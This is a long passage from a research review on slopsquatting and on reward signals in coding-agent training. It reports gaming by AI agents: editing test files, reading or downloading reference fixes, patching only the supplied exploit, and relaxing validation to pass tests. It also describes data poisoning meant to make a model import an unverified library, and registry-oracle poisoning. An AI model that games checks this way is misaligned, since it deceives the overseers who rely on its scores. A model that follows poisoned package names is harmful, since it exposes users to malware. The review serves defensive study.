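The five models invented 2,282 distinct names, including 104 that all five invented. Those 104 are less than 5 percent of the distinct names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or about 42 percent. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of all four companies' models. The earlier versions counted 127 shared names, including 26 Python names that had appeared only in correct import lines.

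Outsiders can register only some of the shared names. Four of the 16 JavaScript names begin with a prefix that npm reserves for an existing organization, and Socket judged the other 12 open to registration. PyPI's security team said that 41 names on an earlier version of the Python list were open, and that its list of forbidden names and its rules on variant spellings blocked the rest. The Python list has since shrunk to 88 names, and Churilov has not recalculated how many of them are open.

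Of the 104 shared names, 54 are one character away from a registered package, so slopsquatting and typosquatting overlap. Churilov offers two explanations for why different companies' models produce the same wrong name. Tutorials and documentation may refer to a package by an informal name, and every company trains on much the same public text. Models may also extend a naming pattern to packages that do not follow it. If either explanation is right, no single company can remove the shared names by correcting its own model. Both are guesses, because Churilov did not examine any model's training data.

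### Who registers the names

Churilov's own list became public by mistake on 30 April 2026, a day after it was shared privately with PyPI's security team and Socket. It stayed online until 7 November. This made it possible to test whether publishing invented names encourages people to register them.

Over those six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or about 1 percent. They took 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones. The main comparison was between published names and unpublished names that four of the five models had invented, matched for length and frequency. In this comparison, people had registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones.

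Publishing the list had no visible effect on the share of names that were registered, but the test was small. It could reliably detect only a rise from 1 percent to about 10.5 percent or more. Few attackers may have known about the list, since the open archive that held it recorded 20 downloads and one outsider made a public copy of the repository.

One of the 25 registered packages was malicious, and npm has since removed it. Two others were empty, and the publisher of one described it as a reservation. Churilov did not inspect the files in the remaining 22. Researchers and security companies also register invented names to keep them from attackers, so the 1 percent figure counts all registrations, not only malicious ones.

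At least 23 of the names the models suggested had already belonged to malicious packages that the registries removed, 13 on npm and ten on PyPI. These are separate from the 25 later registrations. Churilov calls such names natural targets because models still suggest them after the malware is gone. The risk is smaller for the 13 on npm because the registry holds each name with its own placeholder. When Socket reviewed the earlier list of shared names, it judged a name with such a placeholder to be safe from outsiders.

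### Agents that can look a package up

The models in Churilov's test answered once, from memory. An agent can search a registry or the web before it chooses a package, and it sees the error if an installation fails. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* describes an advanced agent that invented a plausible package name, and the build stopped because the package did not exist. An agent can often recover by finding the real package. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no error. A check that only confirms that a package exists will also accept the attacker's package, whether the check runs during the agent's work or during its training.

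Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, found that agents often skip such checks when the name belongs to a GitHub repository rather than a package. When asked to find the repositories of recent popular projects from the project name alone, models gave the wrong owner about 92 percent of the time. The team then asked coding assistants to download one recent project. Depending on the product, the assistant fetched the researchers' substitute repository in 7 to 20 out of 20 attempts.

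Those rates do not apply directly to packages, because a repository address includes the owner's name, which is often hard to guess, whereas users normally know a package by the name they install. But the errors on recent projects suggest that a stronger model may still invent names for software released after its training ended.

The developers of all five models in Churilov's study have since released stronger ones. Churilov also ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money and did not use extended thinking for either Claude model. The study's results are therefore a poor guide to how often a current agent that can reason for longer and has access to a registry would install an invented package.

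In 2026, Hillah and colleagues tested a partly newer group of six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-pro. Each model wrote programs for 189 ordinary Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems that rely heavily on well-known libraries. None of the 1,134 programs imported an invented package. At the rate Churilov measured for Sonnet 4.6 in Python, it alone would have invented a name in about ten of its 189 programs. Sonnet 4.6 appears in both studies, so the difference must come largely from the prompts and from what each study counted. Churilov included installation commands, while Hillah and colleagues counted only imports.

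They then wrote 100 prompts that asked for obscure or invented libraries, often by name. Of the 600 resulting programs, 244 imported a package that did not exist. Sonnet 4.6 imported one for 24 of the 100 prompts and DeepSeek V4-pro for about 51. In many of these programs the false name came from the prompt, so the test measured whether a model would repeat a user's mistake more than whether it would invent a name. A coding agent could make the same error if it read a false package name in an issue or a project's documentation.

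Smaller models invent package names more often. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) gave 300 prompts to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which is small enough to run on a personal computer. Their detector still flagged a package in 28.7 percent of cases after the model had a second attempt. The rate was 0 to 10 percent for several kinds of routine work but reached 73 percent for prompts designed to provoke mistakes. When they passed 85 of the failures to a larger Llama model, it produced acceptable code for only 14.

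The detector raised 179 flags, counting repeats of the same name, and half were for packages that already existed on PyPI. Raj and Sahu describe these packages as squats or poor imitations, but their evidence is weak. The detector relied mostly on how many maintainers a package listed and whether it linked to GitHub, and an old or neglected package can look suspicious by both measures.

### Reported incidents

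In an early experiment, the researcher Lanyado registered a model-invented name on PyPI with an empty package. DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* says that the package was downloaded over 30,000 times in three months and that Alibaba had copied the wrong installation command into the instructions for one of its public projects. Downloads overstate the number of people at risk, because automated services copy and scan new packages. Alibaba's instructions are stronger evidence of the risk, because they show that people at a large company can miss a false name.

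In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered an npm package name that blended the names of two real tools. Eriksen had found the name in 237 GitHub repositories, inside "skills", which are files that tell an agent how to do a particular job (*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, 2026). Eriksen traced the name to a single change in October 2025 that added 47 skills written by a language model. Other users then copied the files, apparently without checking the npx command, though none of the copies was in a major project.

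An unused package normally gets 60 to 100 downloads from automated services on its first day and then none. Eriksen's kept getting one to four a day, which he attributes to agents following the instructions, though the download figures alone cannot rule out people or other software. The package was harmless, but the case shows how an invented name can enter the public repositories that developers use for training data. It is unknown whether any model has learned the name from those repositories.

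OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* counted 788 malicious packages that attackers published on npm in August 2026. The packages installed software for stealing data and controlling the victim's computer remotely. Loupia (2026), in the French news report *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, notes that npm had stopped running most packages' installation scripts automatically. That protection did not help because the malicious code ran when a program imported the package.

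Despite the headlines, the evidence that models invented these names is weak. OpenSourceMalware says only that the names "appear" to be either slopsquatted or randomly generated. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) describes the same campaign as automated, says many of the names combine a few recurring terms, and does not mention models suggesting them. Neither company reports how many people installed the packages.

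None of these accounts identifies anyone who installed malware because a model had invented its name. The closest case is the npm name in Churilov's data that a model invented and someone later used to publish malware. The study does not report whether anyone installed that package, or whether its publisher chose the name because models suggest it.

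## What a passing test rewards and what it misses

Insecure suggestions and invented package names can both come from training a model to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from its own scored attempts. The scores usually come from a project's tests, which mostly check that a feature works and seldom whether an attacker could abuse it. An agent can therefore earn a full score for unsafe code even if nobody has tampered with the repository.

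### How a score changes the agent

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training rule that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compares an agent's attempts at the same task with one another and converts each one's score into an "advantage". Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, use this form:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores in the group vary. A positive advantage makes similar attempts more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The same advantage applies to everything the agent wrote during the attempt, so an edit that fixed the bug and an edit that removed a safeguard get equal credit.

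Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to repair a file-upload function. Two fix it safely, two make the reported problem disappear by removing an input check, and four fail. The project's tests cover only ordinary uploads, so four attempts score 1 and four score 0. The mean and standard deviation of the scores are both 0.5, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each failing attempt gets −1. Training then reinforces the unsafe fixes as strongly as the safe ones.

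If we add a security test that the two unsafe fixes fail, only two attempts score 1, so the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. The sound fixes get about +1.73, and the unsafe fixes get −0.58, the same as the outright failures.

Some graders give partial credit. Wang and colleagues gave a score of 1 to a fix that passed both functional and security tests, 0.5 to one that passed only the functional tests, and −0.5 to one that failed both. This lets the agent learn from partial progress, but unsafe fixes like those in the example still earn 0.5 if they pass the functional tests.

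| Attempts | Functional tests only | Security test added | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sound fixes | +1.00 | +1.73 | +1.35 |
| Two fixes that drop the check | +1.00 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| Four failures | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.96 |

With partial credit, the unsafe fixes still get a positive advantage because their score of 0.5 is above the group's average of 0.125. The rule discourages them only when the average rises above 0.5. For example, if all eight attempts worked and half were unsafe, the unsafe ones would get an advantage of −1.

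Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to rare successes. If only one attempt in eight passes the functional tests, and it passes by dropping the check, its advantage is about +2.65. Training therefore pushes hardest towards an unsafe fix on hard tasks where only the shortcut passes the tests.

### When training has nothing to reinforce

The rule can only reinforce what the agent already does sometimes. If the agent never drops the input check, it never earns a reward for dropping it. Likewise, a security test cannot reinforce a safe fix that the agent never writes.

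A group in which every attempt gets the same score also provides no training signal, because every advantage is zero. If all eight attempts pass the functional tests but four are unsafe, training on that group leaves the unsafe habit unchanged.

Such groups are common. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,699 coding tasks, with eight attempts at each. In one run, 44.7 percent of the groups had equal scores during the first pass through the tasks. This rose to 51.4 percent by the last pass, mainly because the agent solved more of the tasks on every attempt.

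Developers therefore look for tasks that an agent solves only some of the time. Du and colleagues screened their candidate tasks with a different Qwen model, which attempted each one four times. It never solved 72.7 percent of the unscreened pool and always solved another 13.4 percent. They kept the tasks it solved one to three times. This makes training more efficient, but it also concentrates training on tasks with both passing and failing attempts, where a test that accepts an unsafe fix affects what the agent learns.

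### Running the tests or matching the merged fix

Most of the training environments described earlier grade code by running tests. A grader can instead compare the agent's code with the merged fix. Meta's SWE-RL, published in 2025, scored each fix by how closely its text resembled the merged one. This saves the developer the work of building and running each project.

A grader that runs tests accepts any code that passes them, including unsafe fixes. A grader that measures similarity to the code the maintainers merged rewards copying that code. If they merged an upload function without the input check, an agent would earn full marks for leaving the check out and lose marks for adding it, whether the maintainers made an honest mistake or an attacker persuaded them to accept the flaw.

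*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from 186 features in Python projects that programmers unintentionally wrote with a vulnerability and later repaired. Each original version passes the functional tests but fails the security tests. A grader that ran only the functional tests would have accepted it, and a grader that used it as the reference would have given it the highest possible score.

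Even a security fix can be a poor reference. In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) checked merged security fixes by hand and found that some did not remove the underlying cause. They discarded those tasks from their benchmark.

Agents also produce near-copies of merged fixes even when they aren't rewarded for it. On an earlier set of 300 published vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, Shen and colleagues found that, on average, 25 percent of agents' fixes closely matched the developers' own. They suspect that the models memorized the fixes from public repositories. But a small repair may have only one natural form, so similarity alone does not prove memorization.

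### Working code that fails security tests

Zhao and colleagues used SusVibes to measure how often agents repeat the original programmers' mistakes. They removed each feature from its project and had a language model write a request for it that did not mention security. Agents then had to add the feature back. They also reviewed the security tests by hand and rewrote any that would have rejected a safe solution just because it differed from the reference.

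The best combination tested was SWE-agent, an open-source agent program, running Claude 4 Sonnet. It wrote working code for 57 percent of the tasks, but the code was also secure for only 11.8 percent of the tasks, so 79.3 percent of its working solutions were vulnerable. A grader with only the functional tests would have rewarded all of these vulnerable solutions.

Claude 4 Sonnet is now an old model. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran newer ones on the same tasks in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*. GPT-5.4 met the functional standard on 68.8 percent of tasks and the security standard on 20.3 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro met them on 81.9 and 20.8 percent. The comparison with the older result is approximate, because that result came from SWE-agent alone, while the newer figures are averages over SWE-agent and two other agent programs, and the newer standards allowed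 a task-specific number of failed tests. Still, the newer models improved much more at writing working code than at writing secure code. Stronger models have since appeared, and they may do better on both.

In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 105 tasks from C and C++ projects, where memory errors are a common source of vulnerability. For each task, they traced a vulnerability to the change that introduced it, then gave agents the same job in the same version of the project. The best agent produced correct and secure code for 23.8 percent of the tasks. Working but insecure code accounts for less than the remaining 76.2 percent, which also includes code that did not work.

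Lack of ability explains only part of these failures, because an agent can often write the safe version and still not do so by default. Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026), in *PRECEPT*, ran three agent programs on one Qwen model and showed them the security tests that their code had failed. The agents repaired the code in 85.7 percent of cases without breaking it. In a new session, they introduced the same type of vulnerability in 26.7 percent of attempts at related tasks, compared with 27.5 percent for agents that had never seen the earlier failure. The experiment did not retrain the model and used only 14 sequences of tasks.

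Wang and colleagues looked for the reason in the agents' working records on SusVibes. They compared GPT-5.6 Sol with a smaller Qwen model that wrote less secure code, only on tasks where both produced working solutions. The Qwen model was less than half as likely to plan or test for the hidden security problem. Wang and colleagues conclude that such an agent stops once its functional tests pass. A grader with only functional tests would give it full marks at that point.

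When Zhao and colleagues asked agents to identify likely weaknesses first, or told them which kind of weakness to avoid, security improved but the share of working solutions fell by 7 percentage points. A grader that ran only the functional tests would have scored the agents given these instructions lower.

### How often ordinary bug fixes are unsafe

SusVibes and SecureVibeBench contain only tasks on which a programmer is known to have made a security mistake. Most training tasks are ordinary bug reports, so a much smaller share of their solutions should be vulnerable. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) measured how often solutions were vulnerable on more than 20,000 issues from SWE-bench, a collection of GitHub issues paired with the changes that resolved them.

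Researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.3 each issue and the files that the developers had changed. Three static analysers then scanned the files before and after the model's patch. The researchers examined a file only if at least two analysers reported a new problem in it, and one researcher inspected each finding by hand. They confirmed 135 new vulnerabilities in the model's patches and 12 in the developers' merged fixes for the same issues.

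That is less than one vulnerability for every hundred issues, even for the model. The newer GPT-5.4 nano introduced three vulnerabilities on a subset of 2,294 issues, while the developers introduced two. OpenHands, an agent program running an older Claude model, introduced 44 on the same subset, but 35 of them came from three issues.

The method probably misses many vulnerabilities. Le and colleagues tested CodeQL, one of the three analysers, on a separate set of programs with known answers, and it failed to flag 66 percent of the insecure cases. Requiring two tools to agree would miss still more. Sajadi and colleagues also did not limit their count to patches that passed the project's tests, so 135 is not the number of unsafe patches a grader would have rewarded.

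The low rate among merged fixes is reassuring for likeness-based grading because it suggests that few ordinary fixes add a vulnerability that scanners can recognize. But the researchers counted only new vulnerabilities, so the rate does not show how many fixes leave an existing one in place.

### Repairs that stop only the known exploit

A grader can test a vulnerability repair by running an exploit, an input that triggers the flaw. An agent can pass this test by blocking that one input without removing the cause. Shen and colleagues found many such repairs in their study of 300 published vulnerabilities. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3 percent of the tasks when the grader ran only the supplied exploit.

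One of these tasks came from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. The program crashed while reading a function's arguments, but the mistake was in the compiler, which had arranged the arguments wrongly. The developers corrected the compiler, whereas the agent added a check where the program crashed. This check stopped the supplied exploit, but similar inputs still caused the fault through other functions. Some inputs could also produce wrong results without a crash.

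In 92 of the tasks, the developers made their fix outside the functions named in the crash report. In 64 percent of those, the agent changed one of the named functions and still passed.

In response, Shen and colleagues built PatchBench, a benchmark of 213 tasks in which the true cause always lies outside those functions. They moved old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the projects and altered the surrounding code so that an agent could not simply recall the original fix. Their grader runs the supplied exploit, then many related exploits. It also checks that the program still passes its tests and gives the same results as the reference on harmless inputs.

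The top three agents passed over 97 percent of the supplied exploits. Their scores fell to between 75 and 82 percent with the additional exploits and to about 50 percent with all the checks. Across 11 agents, relying on the single exploit inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average.

The additional exploits account for only part of that gap, a drop of roughly 15 to 22 points for the leading agents. Most of the rest comes from repairs that changed how the program behaves on valid input, which is not a security failure. PatchBench leaves out vulnerabilities where the crash report points to the right place, so the gap would probably be smaller on a more typical set of repairs.

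### Faults in the graders themselves

In all these cases, the tests ran correctly but checked too little. An agent can also score highly without doing the intended work, which researchers call reward hacking. Sometimes the grader is broken. Du and colleagues recorded these problems while developing their training system, before adding defences.

| Problem | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| The agent reads the project's change history, which can reveal the fix | 4.6–20.5% |
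| The agent downloads the reference fix | 1.9% |
| The agent edits the test files | 2.4–19.4% |
| The grader applies the reference fix itself | 2.5% |

In the last case, the score doesn't depend on what the agent did, because the grader supplies the solution. Du and colleagues found this fault in about 2.5 percent of the tasks they inspected. They also found graders that needed network access and projects that had not built completely, but did not measure how often these problems occurred.

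In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a language model to write patches that would pass a task's tests without solving the problem, then ran each patch that passed and the merged fix on new inputs to see whether they behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in writing such a patch for 11 of 49 tasks (22.4 percent). The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on an average of 57.8 percent of tasks over three runs.

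Both attackers saw the tests and the first lines of the merged fix, which an agent in training would not normally have. When Rajan withheld the merged fix from Sonnet 5.5, the rate fell to 32 percent. Nearly a third of its passing patches in that experiment matched the merged fix apart from trivial differences, and the model often acknowledged this in the names it gave them. Counting every passing patch as a hack would therefore have greatly overstated the number of hacks.

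These rates measure what the tests allow, and an agent that is trying to solve the task may seldom exploit the weakness. Rajan therefore also examined data that developers had used for training. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, learned from 5,016 recorded agent sessions whose patches had passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of those patches alongside the reference fixes:

| Result | Share of the 873 patches |
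|---|---|
| Behaved differently from the reference on some input | 60.7% |
| Behaved differently on a case that the issue described | 19.4% |
| Judged to be a wrong fix | 6.9% |

Most of the differences were harmless, such as output in a different order or format. A grader based on similarity could have marked down many good solutions for them. But about one patch in 15 was wrong and had still passed the selection for training. With a second model's review, the share ranged from 6.4 to 10.5 percent, depending on whether both reviews had to agree that a patch was wrong.

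At least one of the wrong fixes weakened security. It stopped a login service from requiring an encrypted connection and from checking which method had signed a request. A similar review of sessions behind another open model judged 5.4 percent of 485 patches wrong. One of the wrong patches set a cookie for every subdomain of a website even when the programmer had chosen the setting that should prevent this. Neither case involved an attacker.

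Newer data had a lower rate of wrong fixes. Rajan's review found nine (2.3 percent) in a sample of 384 successful attempts from a collection that NVIDIA released. It also confirmed that 12 of the 1,344 passing solutions on the DeepSWE benchmark's leaderboard were wrong. These are minimum figures, because several models had to agree that a solution was wrong and the extra inputs could miss a fault.

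Repairing the tests by hand does not remove every weakness. SWE-bench Pro's maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing tasks, yet Rajan still found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One of those patches was supposed to add an option for rejecting unsafe command arguments, but it rejected only the two arguments used in the tests.

Language models made all the final judgements about which fixes were wrong, and no person labelled the training cases. Rajan also did not count security flaws separately. The audit therefore shows that unsafe fixes can enter training data without an attacker, but not how common they are.

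### Whether training on these scores makes agents less safe

Unsafe code often passes functional tests, but that alone does not show that training on those tests makes an agent less safe. The sound and unsafe fixes in the opening example got the same advantage, so that update does not directly favour either. Training could shift the agent towards unsafe code if shortcuts pass more often than careful solutions, or the agent could solve more tasks with much the same mix of safe and unsafe code.

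The closest controlled experiment compared weak and strong tests, but it measured correctness rather than security. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on the same 250 short Python problems. One copy was scored on the original tests, about three per problem, and the other on a separate set of about 105 per problem. Zhang repeated the training with five random seeds and registered the main analysis in advance.

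After 400 training steps, the two versions performed almost equally well on new problems. The model trained on the larger test set was ahead by 0.20 percentage points, with an upper bound of 0.75. Two other small models gave results within the same preset margin.

The weak tests had nevertheless rewarded many wrong programs. Zhang reviewed 2,821 attempts by the Qwen model that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. He found that about 48 percent contained real bugs, while the rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the tests. The share of wrongly rewarded attempts was the same early in training as later, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong answers. This suggests that training rewarded errors the model was already making rather than teaching it to look for gaps in the tests.

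The result is reassuring only for small models, short problems and brief training. A coding agent makes many more decisions in each attempt, and a change in how it handles passwords or permissions might barely affect an average score for correctness. Zhang also cites an experiment by Egashira and colleagues (2026) in which consistently rewarding certain wrong answers in arithmetic caused training to stall or collapse. Random scoring errors did much less damage because they varied from one attempt to the next.

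Le and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, using a reward based half on functional tests and half on a separate security measure. The table shows how many programs were both working and secure in tests that the models had not trained on.

| Security measure used in training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | 38.75% | 57.13% |
| Model trained to score code security | 29.46% | 54.50% |
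| Attacks run against the program | 49.27% | 68.70% |

With the first two measures, the smaller model's training score kept rising while its performance on the new tests eventually fell. The agent got better at satisfying the grader but not at writing secure, working code. The result combines security and functionality, so it does not show how much of the fall came from security alone. All the versions also included some reward for security, so the experiment does not show what would have happened with functional tests alone.

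Wang and colleagues used actual security tests and found that training could improve security. They first taught a Qwen model to plan for security problems and write tests for them. They then trained it with the partial-credit scores from the earlier example, which further improved the security of its code. When the model only imitated sessions that had ended in secure code, it got better at completing tasks but not reliably better at completing them securely. Choosing sessions by their final result apparently did not teach it what made the code secure.

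Zhang and Rajan both cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training, a form of reward hacking, also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. Zhang points out that the wrong programs in the weak-test experiment looked like honest attempts, so they may not have the same effect. An agent that edits its own tests is closer to what MacDiarmid and colleagues studied than an agent that forgets an input check.

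None of these experiments trains one agent on functional tests alone and an otherwise identical agent on functional and security tests, then compares the security of their code. Such a comparison would also have to define "less safe", because an agent can become more capable of writing secure code and still give its users more working code that is insecure. On SusVibes, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 20.8 percent of tasks securely, against 11.8 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet. If the security figure counts only working code, as the benchmark's usual measure does, DeepSeek V4 Pro also produced working but insecure solutions for more of the tasks, about 61 percent against 45 percent. The two models differ in far more than their training rewards, so these results do not show what caused the differences.

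## Whether training could steer an agent's choice of packages

A coding agent can change both a project's code and the outside packages the project depends on. Tests can miss a bad choice of package just as they miss unsafe code, so rewards based on tests could leave it uncorrected. There is much less evidence on whether such rewards could also teach an agent to prefer a particular package.

### How agents choose dependencies now

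In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests to 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. Agents wrote 33,596 of the pull requests and people wrote 6,618. Of the agents' changes, 45 percent added a package, 29.5 percent removed one and 25.5 percent changed a package's version.

For every package that a pull request added or updated, the researchers looked up the chosen version in a public vulnerability database. They counted only vulnerabilities disclosed before the pull request was submitted, so agents weren't blamed for flaws not yet known. They calculated the net security effect as the number of changes that fixed a known vulnerability minus the number that introduced one.

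| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency changes | 53,277 | 63,785 |
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable versions chosen | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Changes that fixed a known vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net security effect | −98 | +1,316 |

A patched version was already available for 86.58 percent of the agents' vulnerable choices and 83.31 percent of the people's. The agents' mistakes were harder to fix because reaching a patched version meant moving to a new major version in 36.8 percent of cases, compared with 12.9 percent for people, and such a move often breaks existing code. Agents may be recalling old version numbers from their training data, but the study did not test this.

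The net effect exaggerates the difference in judgement. About four-fifths of the gap between −98 and +1,316 comes from people fixing more vulnerabilities, and only a fifth from agents introducing more. The human pull requests also averaged almost ten dependency changes each, against fewer than two for the agents, so the two groups were probably doing different work. Some of the people may have set out to update insecure packages. Singla and colleagues say they do not know whether the tasks were comparable, and they treat the human figures as context. The difference between 2.46 and 1.64 percent depends less on how many security updates each group made, though it could also reflect different tasks.

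The study also measured carelessness about known flaws, which is different from choosing a malicious package. A new package from an attacker would count as safe until someone reported it to the database.

A score based on passing tests shows almost nothing about whether the agent chose safe packages. A vulnerable version of a library usually does the same job as the patched one, and the flaw matters only when someone sends the library hostile input. If the grader runs in a container with every package already installed, the version number the agent writes in the project's dependency file may also have no effect on the score.

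Singla and colleagues therefore propose DepDec-Bench, a benchmark that would score an agent's dependency choices as well as whether its code passes the tests. Each task would fix a copy of the repository and a date, so that the grader could check which vulnerabilities were public at the time. In one example, some date-parsing tests fail in a project that already has a suitable library. An agent would pass by using that library and fail by adding another or writing its own parser. Agents would attempt each task with and without the project's dependency rules in the prompt, to distinguish following a rule from making a sound choice unprompted. The paper sets out the design and lists running current agents on the benchmark as a next step.

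Models already favour some packages over others. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) asked two models 100 times each to complete a line of code that imports a machine-learning package. DeepSeek-v3 chose scikit-learn every time and GPT-4o chose it 98 times. The setting they used makes a model's answers nearly identical between tries, but more random settings added little variety. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which models favoured particular cloud companies and sometimes replaced the service in a user's existing code without being asked. These experiments tested finished models, so we cannot tell from them which stage of training produced the preferences.

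### What rewards would need to teach a preference

Training by imitation can change which package a model imports. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on 20,000 coding examples with written reasoning, after poisoning the reasoning in 1 percent of them. They aimed to make the model import an unverified library, named much like a popular one, whenever a user asked for web-scraping code. The training examples included no such requests, and the poisoned ones kept their correct final answers. The paper reports success rates above 70 percent on its target tasks, which also included inserting advertisements and false claims. But the model learned by imitating text, and no grader scored its choice of package.

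In reinforcement learning, the agent has no example to copy, so rewards can teach it to prefer a particular package only if it already tries that package sometimes. The training environment must also make the package available, and the grader must give higher scores to attempts that use it.

The training rule compares attempts at the same task, so passing the tests is not enough for training to favour a package. Suppose that four of eight attempts use library A and four use library B. If two attempts with each library pass, the average advantage is zero for both, and the update favours neither. If three of the A attempts pass but only one of the B attempts does, the A attempts average +0.5 and the B attempts −0.5, so training shifts the agent towards A. A package that works as well as its competitors gains nothing on average, although in a small group, attempts with one package may pass more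 often by chance.

Agents have used package registries during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's models, describes an agent that had to fix a bug in pytest, a Python testing tool. The agent installed a newer release, in which the developers had already fixed the bug, and read its source code. In another task, the agent checked which newer versions of the faulty package were available. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes agents taking a similar shortcut by using Python's package installer to download source code that contained the answer.

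In the pytest case, the agent tried the package and the environment supplied it. A copied fix can also pass the tests, so all three conditions can hold for a habit of using the registry in a certain way. But the useful package changes from task to task, so training would mainly reinforce the habit of looking for newer releases. Training would reinforce a preference for one package only if choosing it were rewarded repeatedly, in tasks where the agent had a real choice. Bug fixes probably offer few such choices, since the project already has its libraries and a small repair seldom needs a new one.

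Common precautions also limit what an agent can try. To stop agents from finding published fixes, including those in other versions of a package, Xiaomi's developers blocked network access from the containers in which the agents work. They kept the outside packages that each project needs to be rebuilt offline. Blocking the network also keeps out malicious packages that are not already in the container. An agent that tries to install something new gets an error, so it can choose only among packages that the environment's builder has installed.

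Some environments do allow network access. The agents in *Agent Lightning v1.0* could reach GitHub and a package registry before the developers added safeguards, and Du and colleagues found graders that needed network access to run.

In some training, setting up the project is the whole task. *PIPer* (2025) describes training a model to write scripts that prepare a repository to run. Running every script in its own container would have taken a lot of computing resources, so the researchers had another language model read each script and predict whether it would finish without an error and how many problems a code checker would find afterwards. The choice of packages can directly affect this reward, but scoring doesn't install them, so the reward depends on what the judging model predicts about them.

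Other graders judge more than test results, which might discourage unnecessary packages. For most of its coding tasks, Xiaomi uses a model to rank the solutions that pass, partly by whether they change only what is necessary, so a solution that adds an unneeded dependency should rank lower. Xiaomi also audited models trained without this ranking. Under pressure to pass more tests, they increasingly relaxed validation checks, suppressed errors and changed configuration to suit the evaluation. This is some of the most direct evidence that rewarding test results can teach an agent bad habits, though the examples in *MiMo-V2.6* do not include new dependencies.

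Developers have observed agents fetching packages during training and have shown that they can restrict which packages are available. It remains untested whether attempts that use one package score consistently better, and whether the agent then chooses that package more often in new projects. Researchers do not appear to have published a comparison of the packages an agent chooses before and after reinforcement learning.

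### When the registry decides which names are valid

Some researchers train models directly on package names to stop them from inventing any. The training needs a way to check which names are real, and the obvious way is to look them up in the registry. This creates the only published link between slopsquatting and training.

In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) had a model write code for a set of prompts and then name the packages the code needed. A program looked up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's package list. Training made the model more likely to give names on the list and less likely to give names missing from it. The researchers repeated the process with new answers and reworded prompts so that the model would not memorize the right response to each prompt.

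The quantity that training tries to reduce, called the loss, has three parts:

loss = 1.00 × L(valid names) + 1.25 × L(invented names) + 1.00 × L(other text)

The first part falls when the model becomes more likely to write a valid name. The second falls when the model becomes less likely than the original model to write an invented one. The third keeps the rest of its output close to the original model's. In an early version without the third part, the model's coding ability deteriorated badly.

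The team tested the method on two DeepSeek-Coder models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of invented names fell from 21.23 to 2.56 percent, and average performance on standard coding tests rose from 66.98 to 68.57 percent. In the 16-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 27.75 to 6.13 percent, but coding performance dropped by about 4 percentage points. The starting rates were high because the researchers chose 20 prompts that produced many invented names. The 40 test prompts were new wordings of those 20, so the experiment shows little about unrelated tasks.

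One prompt shows how far this training can shift a model's choice of packages. When asked for a Python web framework, the model at first strongly favoured two invented names. By the end of training it almost never chose them, and two real packages had gone from near zero probability to near certainty. The training signal is much more precise than a test score because it marks the package name itself, rather than the whole attempt, as right or wrong.

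The change may also carry over only partly to the code a model writes. Spracklen and colleagues measured success mainly by asking the model which packages were required or useful. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) introduces a related method, BOUND, that adjusts only the parts of a model most closely linked to invented package names. BOUND reduced the rate of invented names by 65.4 percent when researchers asked for package recommendations with new prompts, but by only 34.0 percent for installation commands and 12.8 percent for generated code.

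Both methods depend on accurately distinguishing real package names from invented ones. Spracklen and colleagues warn that an attacker could corrupt the registry data by registering names that models invent. They call this oracle poisoning, because "oracle" is a common term for a source of correct labels. The registry lookup would then classify the invented names as valid. Training would reinforce the mistakes it was supposed to remove, and nothing in the process would reveal the error.

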